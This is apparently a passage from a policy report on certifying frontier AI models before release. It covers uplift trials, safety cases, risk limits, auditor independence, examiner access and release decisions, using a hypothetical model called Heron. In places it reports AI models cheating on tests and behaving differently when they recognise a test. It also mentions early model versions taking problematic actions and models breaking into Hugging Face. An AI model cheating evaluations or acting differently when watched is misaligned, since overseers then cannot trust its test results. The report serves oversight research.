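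A certificate stating that Heron cheated in 1% of tests therefore doesn't establish that it will cheat in 1% of jobs, which is what a customer needs to know. Examiners can narrow the gap between tests and real use by building tests from records of real work, and by checking whether Heron behaves differently in scenarios it identifies as tests in its reasoning. After release, the developer can compare the test results with what it finds by monitoring real use, and the certificate for the API could lapse if the two diverge. The developer can't see most use of the downloadable version, so it has to make the comparison before release, perhaps during a trial period on its own servers.

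### Trials with people

A model can answer questions about laboratory work and still be of little help to someone doing it. The direct way to measure how much it helps is a randomized trial, in which researchers give the model to some people but not others and compare how far each group gets with the work.

The largest public example is a study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without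 the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Those who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

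The trial was too small to prove that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely success rate with AI at about 1.4 times the rate without it, again with an upper limit of 2.6.

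Suppose a certifier prohibits models from more than doubling a novice's chance of success. The mid-2025 models pass if examiners have to show that a model breaks this rule, but fail if the developer has to show that its model complies, because the data can't exclude a factor of 2.6. A release certificate is supposed to give assurance, so the developer should have the burden of proof, and that makes large trials necessary.

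Computer-based studies are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, often close to or above expert level. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because laboratory work takes steady hands and the ability to recognize a healthy cell culture by eye, which written questions don't test. The laboratory participants who had AI also didn't use it very well, and 40% of them never uploaded an image to a model.

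For that reason, Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A determined attacker would learn to use the model well, and might already have some training. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder than the one they studied.

The results were also old when they came out. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, after Anthropic had released newer models. No developer will wait eight months for a certificate. Trials could still be worth their cost for calibrating cheaper tests. If examiners ran one every year or two, they would know roughly how a given score on a written test relates to results in the lab, and could use the written test for the releases in between.

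### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Someone has to combine these results into one judgment of whether the model is safe enough to release. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs make such judgments with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case consists of a top claim, smaller claims that together would make it true, and evidence for each smaller claim.

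*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four groups. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy and would not cause one even if it could, or that other AI systems, which people already have good reason to trust, judge it safe. Capability tests support the argument from inability, safeguard tests support the argument from control, and tests for cheating support the argument from trustworthiness. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested weakens the evidence for trustworthiness the most.

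Suppose Heron scores too well in biology for its developer to argue inability. The top claim for the API might be: "For the next six months, Heron with its present safeguards will not give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon." The developer could support it like this (the numbers are invented):

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stop nearly every attempt | Examiners made 3,000 attempts and none succeeded | Attackers find a method that the examiners didn't think of |
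| Staff quickly catch people who get through | Examiners staged 40 breaches and staff closed 38 of the accounts within an hour | A real attacker spreads the work over many accounts |
| A novice gains little from an hour of access | A laboratory trial of an older model, and written tests of Heron | Heron is a much better teacher than the older model |

The first row allows up to 1,000 successes in a million attempts. In the second row, staff missed two of 40 breaches, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the miss rate. Together, these bounds allow up to 150 successes in a million attempts to go unnoticed for more than an hour.

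The figure of 150 assumes that getting past the filters makes it no easier to get past the staff. This assumption isn't in the table, and it is the weakest part of the evidence. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool the filters may fool the staff with the same disguise, in which case the staff could miss nearly all of the 1,000. The evidence can't rule this out. No examiner ever beat the filters, so the examiners had to switch them off to stage the 40 breaches, and the staff have never faced anyone skilled enough to get through. A certifier might therefore ask for better attackers, or for a second kind of monitoring that doesn't rely on the text of the requests.

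Laying out the argument this way makes such gaps easier to find and shows which results matter. If Heron's cheating rate doubled, this case would stay the same, but a separate case about loss of control would change. For the downloadable version, the first two rows no longer apply, so the developer would have to rely on the third, with evidence from altered copies of the weights.

A well-structured safety case can still be bad. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI developer that wants to launch soon has the same temptation, so the certifier should have someone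 whose job is to argue against the case.

The certifier should also say how much the case relies on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for this. At the lowest, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues describe the top two levels as not yet feasible.

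### How much risk is acceptable?

"Safe enough" has to be defined as a number, or at least as a level that two certifiers would apply in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues place setting this limit at the planning stage of risk management, before anyone has analysed the risk. The limit should come first because a company that has already seen its results can pick one just above them.

The companies' frameworks mostly don't specify how safe a model must be before release. In the versions METR compared in December 2025, Anthropic aimed to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, and Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards". Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, but they choose the tiers themselves.

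One proposal is to borrow a risk limit from an older industry. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most an industry should impose on any member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits work for a chemical plant, which endangers the people nearby, but a pandemic could endanger everyone. For eight billion people, a 1 in a million risk means 8,000 expected deaths a year, the same as a 0.1% annual chance of an event that kills eight million. Few people would call that acceptable, so a limit for AI would have to account for the size of the disaster as well as the risk to each person.

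The limit would also have to be one that evidence can test. Suppose a regulator allows Heron a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened, and that 50 people a year seriously try to misuse it, making 200 attempts each. Of those 10,000 attempts, up to ten could get past the filters, and staff would miss up to 15% of the ten, or 1.5. To stay within the limit, each attempt that staff miss must then have less than a 1 in 15,000 chance of leading to an attack. A trial with 153 people is far too small to establish that, and the figure of 50 people is a guess.

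A second approach compares the model with what people could do without it. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. This avoids estimating the total risk of an attack, but the baseline must stay fixed. If each developer instead compares its new model with those already on the market, ten successive releases could each raise the risk by a seemingly acceptable 10% and together multiply it by 2.6. Developers of open-weight models will still object that refusing their release achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available for download, and they may be right on that narrow point.

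The most practical proposal combines a risk limit with capability tests. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest stating how much additional risk of a given harm is too much, then using that figure to help set limits on capability. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on the capability limits, because examiners can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach to companies for now but think regulators should eventually set the risk level. For Heron, a regulator might choose the 1 in 10,000 figure, and the certifier would have to publish how it got from that figure to a pass mark in biology, including the guess about the 50 people.

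## Who examines a model, with what access and who pays

Somebody has to attack Heron 3,000 times, stage the 40 breaches and check the developer's reasoning. The developer's own staff know the model best, but their employer loses money every week that Heron stays unreleased. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient unless the developer is paying them, but they know much less about the model unless the developer gives them inside access. Much of the argument over who should examine frontier models is about how to give outsiders that access without making them dependent on the developer.

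### Five possible examiners

| Examiner | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who sees the secrets | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | Only the company | The developer |
| A government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Officials, under secrecy rules | The institute's head and the minister above it |
| A licensed private auditor | Usually the developer, from a government list | Usually the developer | The auditor, under contract | The auditor, which can lose its licence |
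| An industry standards body | Its board | The member companies | The body's staff, who may see several rivals' secrets | The board, and a regulator if there is one above it |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | At present, the developer | At present, often the developer | The evaluators, who see much of what an employee sees | The developer, while the evaluators risk their reputation |

Developers would still test their own models under any of these arrangements, because nobody else has the model during training. An outside examiner can check that work, repeat some of it and add tests the developer didn't think of.

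The American government institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. Government examiners can use classified knowledge that no private auditor could put in a test, such as which step a past weapons programme failed at. They also work for politicians, who may want one company's model released and another's held back.

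Licensed private auditors are often called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the general idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets a required outcome, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a pathogen, and private firms work out how to check it. The government licenses the firms whose methods it judges good enough, inspects them, and can take a licence away. Developers choose among the licensed firms, which compete for their business.

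Supporters hope that competition among testers will produce better and faster tests than a ministry would. It could equally produce easier tests, since the developers paying for them want to pass. Developers have more reason to seek an easy test if passing also gives them some protection in lawsuits, as some versions of the design would allow.

A standards body would build its tests once and use them on every member's models, which would save money. But its members are competitors, and the largest could write rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

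*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wants the leading American and Chinese companies to test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and computers to do this, and no wish to favour Heron. However, they would get an early look at a competitor's product, and two companies that examine each other every few months might both become lenient.

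### An aviation agency or a brokers' watchdog

The heads of two leading AI companies published rival designs for certifying AI models in the summer of 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. It compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. It proposes a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

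Amodei says the tester could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The second option is close to the IVO design. He writes that Anthropic previously backed transparency laws instead of compulsory testing because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He thinks Mythos Preview resolved that uncertainty for hacking.

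The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and put questions to the company, then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. Anthropic admits that a mature set of evaluators doesn't exist yet.

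Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the other design in July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

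Under this plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on the body's benchmarks. At first, its developer would submit it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, every such model, open or closed, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. Companies would provide most of the funding. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board, and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

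Hassabis expects the body to consult the companies about its first tests but later to write its own and keep them secret. That matters for Heron because a developer that helped write the tests would have an obvious advantage on them.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the main disagreement as whether the government alone should have the final say. Amodei wants a federal agency to have the power to block releases from the outset, while Hassabis would start with voluntary review. OpenAI's proposal, made eight days before Anthropic's, would give evaluators no power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that OpenAI had specified the parts that would override state laws in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest depends.

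Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then began discussing a joint body. The talks were under way before Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

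Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The group is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea.

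The planned body would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and accredit outside auditors. Wallstreetcn reports that the working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave that to CAISI and others. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but could be included later if their models were capable enough. The API version of Heron might therefore be assessed while the downloadable version was not.

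Without a government behind it, the new body would lack the legal backing that makes FINRA effective. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. An AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked the verdict on its model. Stan notes that the companies had not said what enforcement powers their body would have.

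### From a customer's login to the company's files

The developer has to decide what to show any examiner. The levels of access below run roughly from least to most sensitive, though companies often grant a mixture.

| Access to Heron | What examiners can do with it | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public API | Attack the safeguards as a customer would | What Heron could do if the safeguards failed |
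| A version without safeguards | Measure dangerous abilities directly | Whether Heron is holding back |
| Its written reasoning and the probability it gives each word | Look for signs that it recognizes a test | What happens inside the network |
| The weights and internal signals | Strip out the refusals, or search for internal signs of lying | Why training produced this behaviour |
| Training records | See what training rewarded, and whether test questions leaked into the data | What nobody wrote down |
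| Staff, internal messages and tools | Ask about failed tests and rejected safeguards | What staff choose to hide |

An examiner should begin with the claims in the safety case and ask for the access needed to check each one. A customer's login is enough to check the claim "Heron refuses requests for help with pathogens", but checking "Heron's developer has reported every test that went badly" requires records and conversations.

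Posting Heron's weights would give everybody the first four levels of access at once, except for any probability or reasoning data tied to the developer's own service. That would help independent researchers, but nobody could withdraw the model they were examining. The training records and the staff would still be unavailable, so a certifier needs to ask for access to them even when the model is open.

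Deep access creates a security risk, because attackers would want to steal a copy of Heron without safeguards, and a small auditor may be easier to steal from than a large AI company. Anthropic would require evaluators to protect such copies in proportion to the possible damage. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. In other cases, an AI system could read secret documents and summarize them for the auditors, though the auditors would then have to trust it.

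### How much access is enough?

Companies tend to resist giving access and auditors tend to ask for more, mostly without measurements of how much an audit needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to provide some in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied how deep the probe's access to a model went, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times to see when more of one resource made up for less of another.

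Researchers compared the benefits of asking a model more questions and of seeing inside it on three tasks. In one, a probe had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give yes-or-no answers, which the researchers had trained for the purpose. When the probe was reasonably large, asking more questions cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap between the groups can run from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor can see outputs without access to the model's internals.

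Another task tested whether an auditor could catch a dishonest developer. The developer received a question but sometimes returned the model's response to a different one, chosen to look plausible. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of questions or the size of the probe. Scores rose by 0.08 on average when the probes were also given the model's raw score, by another 0.06 with the last internal layer, and by 0.05 with the first.

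The last task was to spot lies by four open-weight language models, using the same kind of score. In a fairly typical result, for Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama, access to one internal layer made most of the difference and further layers added almost nothing. On average across the models, 100 transcripts with one internal layer gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without any (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score reached 0.98. Mistral's model was an exception because extra transcripts could make up for having no internal access. A rule that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

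In all those lies, the model was following instructions to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data often lowered the score, probably because the probes had learned peculiarities of the lies they trained on. An examiner shouldn't certify Heron as honest just because a lie detector that scored 98% on familiar lies found nothing.

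Two of the study's three tasks used tiny models, and its auditor was a neural network, a poor substitute for an experienced person who can follow up a strange answer. The study also left out documents, logs and interviews. Still, the results suggest how examiners could bargain over access. If Heron's developer refuses to share all the model's internal layers, examiners looking for lies could accept the last one along with several thousand transcripts. For a fairness check, they might not need internal access. They should be least willing to give up access when they suspect that the developer is showing them something other than the real model, because extra questions did not help in that case.

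Brundage and colleagues designed their four assurance levels around that last problem. AAL-1, the lowest, is their baseline for all frontier AI, and they want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1, examiners might test the copy of Heron that the developer gives them and accept the developer's word that customers will get the same one. At AAL-2, they would have more confidential information, rely less on such statements, and also examine the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions. A certificate for Heron should state the assurance level next to the verdict.

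Recent practice has sometimes fallen well short of this. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

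### Evaluators with a desk inside

Embedded evaluators work in a developer's offices but belong to another organization. They can follow a model's development over months, whereas an outside examiner would get a finished model and a limited time to test it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's, follow the decisions behind training and release, and talk directly to staff. They could learn, for example, that Heron's developer had tried a safeguard, found it useless and left it out of the system card.

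In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, an evaluation group that measures time horizons. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. The following month they produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

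Such closeness can weaken an examiner's independence. Evaluators who eat lunch with the staff every day may come to share their view of what counts as a serious risk, and a company can decline to renew the access of those who don't. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out some protections. It says that evaluators should have full editorial control and no pay that depends on their findings, and that AI companies shouldn't own or govern them or have other significant business with them. It also asks each company to embed evaluators from several organizations and let them explain where they disagree.

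Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on the day the letter appeared. The partnership is hard to reconcile with the condition about other business, because in December 2025 the two companies had formed a joint business group to sell AI services and said they would train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture may do the evaluations well, and a separate specialist unit, Faculty, will lead them. But a harsh finding about Claude would also reflect badly on something Accenture sells. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying for the work while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

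Access is also useful only to people who know what to do with it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests when METR's team moved in. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave unless someone also sets measurement standards, requires companies to fix faults and decides who is responsible for what.

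### What happened when somebody else chose the auditor

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants in heavily polluting industries there had to have their emissions audited every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to new rules.

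The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under those rules and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians revisited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants carried on as before, and the researchers measured their true emissions too.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, so the reports weren't merely careless. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under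 both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the old arrangement was evidently a bigger problem than dishonest individuals.

Because Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, we can't tell from the trial how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Soot is also easier to recheck than an AI model's behaviour, and Gujarat had dozens of auditors who could do much the same job. But most of the new rules could apply to Heron. Its developer would pay a fixed fee into a common fund. The certifier would pick the examiners at random from a list, and a second team would repeat a random tenth of their tests without knowing the first results.

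Anthropic proposes that a government agency rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, to stop what it calls "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. In high-stakes cases, the agency could assign the best-rated evaluators to developers at random. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that Congress set up to inspect accounting firms after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would answer to someone besides their customers.

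Random assignment doesn't help if the regulator relies on the manufacturer anyway. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, doesn't have the staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do checks on its behalf. This worked for a long time. No passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, new software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA officials didn't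 learn of the change.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been badly compromised by conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but by then two 737 MAX crashes had killed everyone on board.

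An AI certifier would be tempted to delegate for the same reason. Delegation might be acceptable for routine work, such as running a standard chemistry test on Heron while the certifier's staff watch. The 737 MAX suggests that outsiders should decide which parts of the model matter most and judge any change that makes one of those parts more powerful. If Heron's developer let the model run unsupervised for a day instead of an hour, the developer would have to tell the certifier directly before release, and couldn't let its own staff decide that the change was minor.

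### Fifteen million dollars

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million a year, which some proposals would raise to $100 million. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into evaluation over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, about 13 times CAISI's current budget and twice the proposed one. Heron's training run, at the $108 million assumed earlier, cost more than seven times CAISI's current annual budget.

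An examination might cost roughly $2 million. That assumes 20 specialists working for six weeks, at $300,000 a year each including overheads, which comes to about $700,000, plus $1.3 million for computing, new test tasks and skilled attackers. If CAISI did nothing else, it could examine seven models a year on its present budget, or 50 on the larger one. Anthropic's three unreleased models came from a four-month period. At that pace, Anthropic alone would produce nine a year, more than the present budget would cover.

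More money wouldn't immediately produce more examiners. If METR placed a team of six in each of the six companies that have pledged to the White House to hire auditors, it would need 36 people for that work alone. The field is also small enough that the same people are considered for several roles. Wallstreetcn reports that the possible scientific advisers to the new industry body included Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, although the working group hadn't approached everyone on its list. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the people who know most about the subject.

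The shortage partly supports an objection from David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", with models waiting in long queues for approval as American drivers do for licences. Seven examinations a year would certainly create a queue. Sacks also argues that China wouldn't accept the same constraints, and money can't solve that problem. But AI companies can easily afford to shorten the queue, and the Gujarat trial suggests that they can safely pay as long as someone else chooses the examiner and hands over the fee. A 2% levy on the cost of training would raise about $2.2 million from Heron's developer, enough to pay for Heron's examination.

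## How a release is approved, restricted or refused

After the examiners report on Heron, someone has to decide whether to release it to customers. At present that person nearly always works for the developer and follows a procedure the developer wrote.

### Who signs

If Heron were an Anthropic model, it would fall under the company's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by the model itself, and the automation of research. Staff would test Heron for each danger, compare the results with a written threshold and choose safeguards to match. If Heron were significantly more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, the company would also publish an analysis of how Heron changed the risks.

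Experts at Anthropic write the risk assessment, and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the framework, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the release can go ahead. Anthropic then informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the board's members. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only when it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a release adds little danger because rival models already pose the same danger. The Trust can also demand an outside review.

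At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can anonymously report a breach of the framework, but a poor judgment doesn't count as a breach. An employee who thinks the two signatories have misread the biology results can object but has no formal way under the framework to overturn the decision.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version promises less, and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

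Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews both and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025) calls for a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

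### Holding back Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff saw signs that it would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company then, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic also reports that early internal versions took a few problematic actions, and that it noticed faults in its own safety processes only after staff had used the model.

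Testing showed how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview could hack without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would release the model to selected partners, who could use it only for cybersecurity work. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Claude Mythos* that it was the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had at first withheld from the public entirely.

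Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to restrict the release of Mythos Preview. The company states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from" the framework, and none of the framework's four thresholds is about hacking. It judged the risk of catastrophe from the dangers the framework does cover to be low. Apparently it could have sold the model to the public without breaking its own rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later assessment, Mowshowitz finds it odd that hacking is still not among the main dangers.

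A certifier's fixed list of dangers could also omit a serious one. If an official body had copied Anthropic's list in March 2026, it would have had no grounds for refusing Mythos Preview. Written criteria therefore need a clause that lets the certifier refuse a model over a serious unlisted danger, as long as the certifier publishes its reasons.

On 9 June, nine weeks after imposing the restriction, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a user asks about certain risky topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A small group of security organizations got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

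### Below the line in biology

In November 2026 Anthropic had to judge the latest version, Mythos 5.2, against its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for rare experts in designing a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The model would have to let that team do work for which it would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

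When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it placed the model below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

For Mythos 5.2, much of the evidence came from exercises in which people used the model on hard scientific problems. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results, up from 8.4 days for results obtained with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited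 papers of little relevance and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the conclusion but not with the method. He says the company gathers data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little, and then decides by feel. He wants to know what number would have met the threshold, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump before it happened.

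Similar doubts had come up about the previous version. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside reading of the public evidence, noted how heavily Anthropic relies on labour-intensive exercises. These are hard for outsiders to repeat, so the public has to trust the company's account of them.

Anthropic also wrote the threshold. In a revision that took effect on 26 May, Anthropic (2026) reworded CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, which it had found hard to place against the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts and omits other ways a model could help. The new definition may well be better, but a company that changes its own threshold just before a close decision can't expect outsiders to take that on trust.

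Crossing CB-2 wouldn't have stopped the release. For a model that crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and share what it learns about the threat with policymakers. It recommends that the industry do considerably more, including defending model weights against well-funded thieves, but doesn't promise to do all of that alone.

### What an official decision would add

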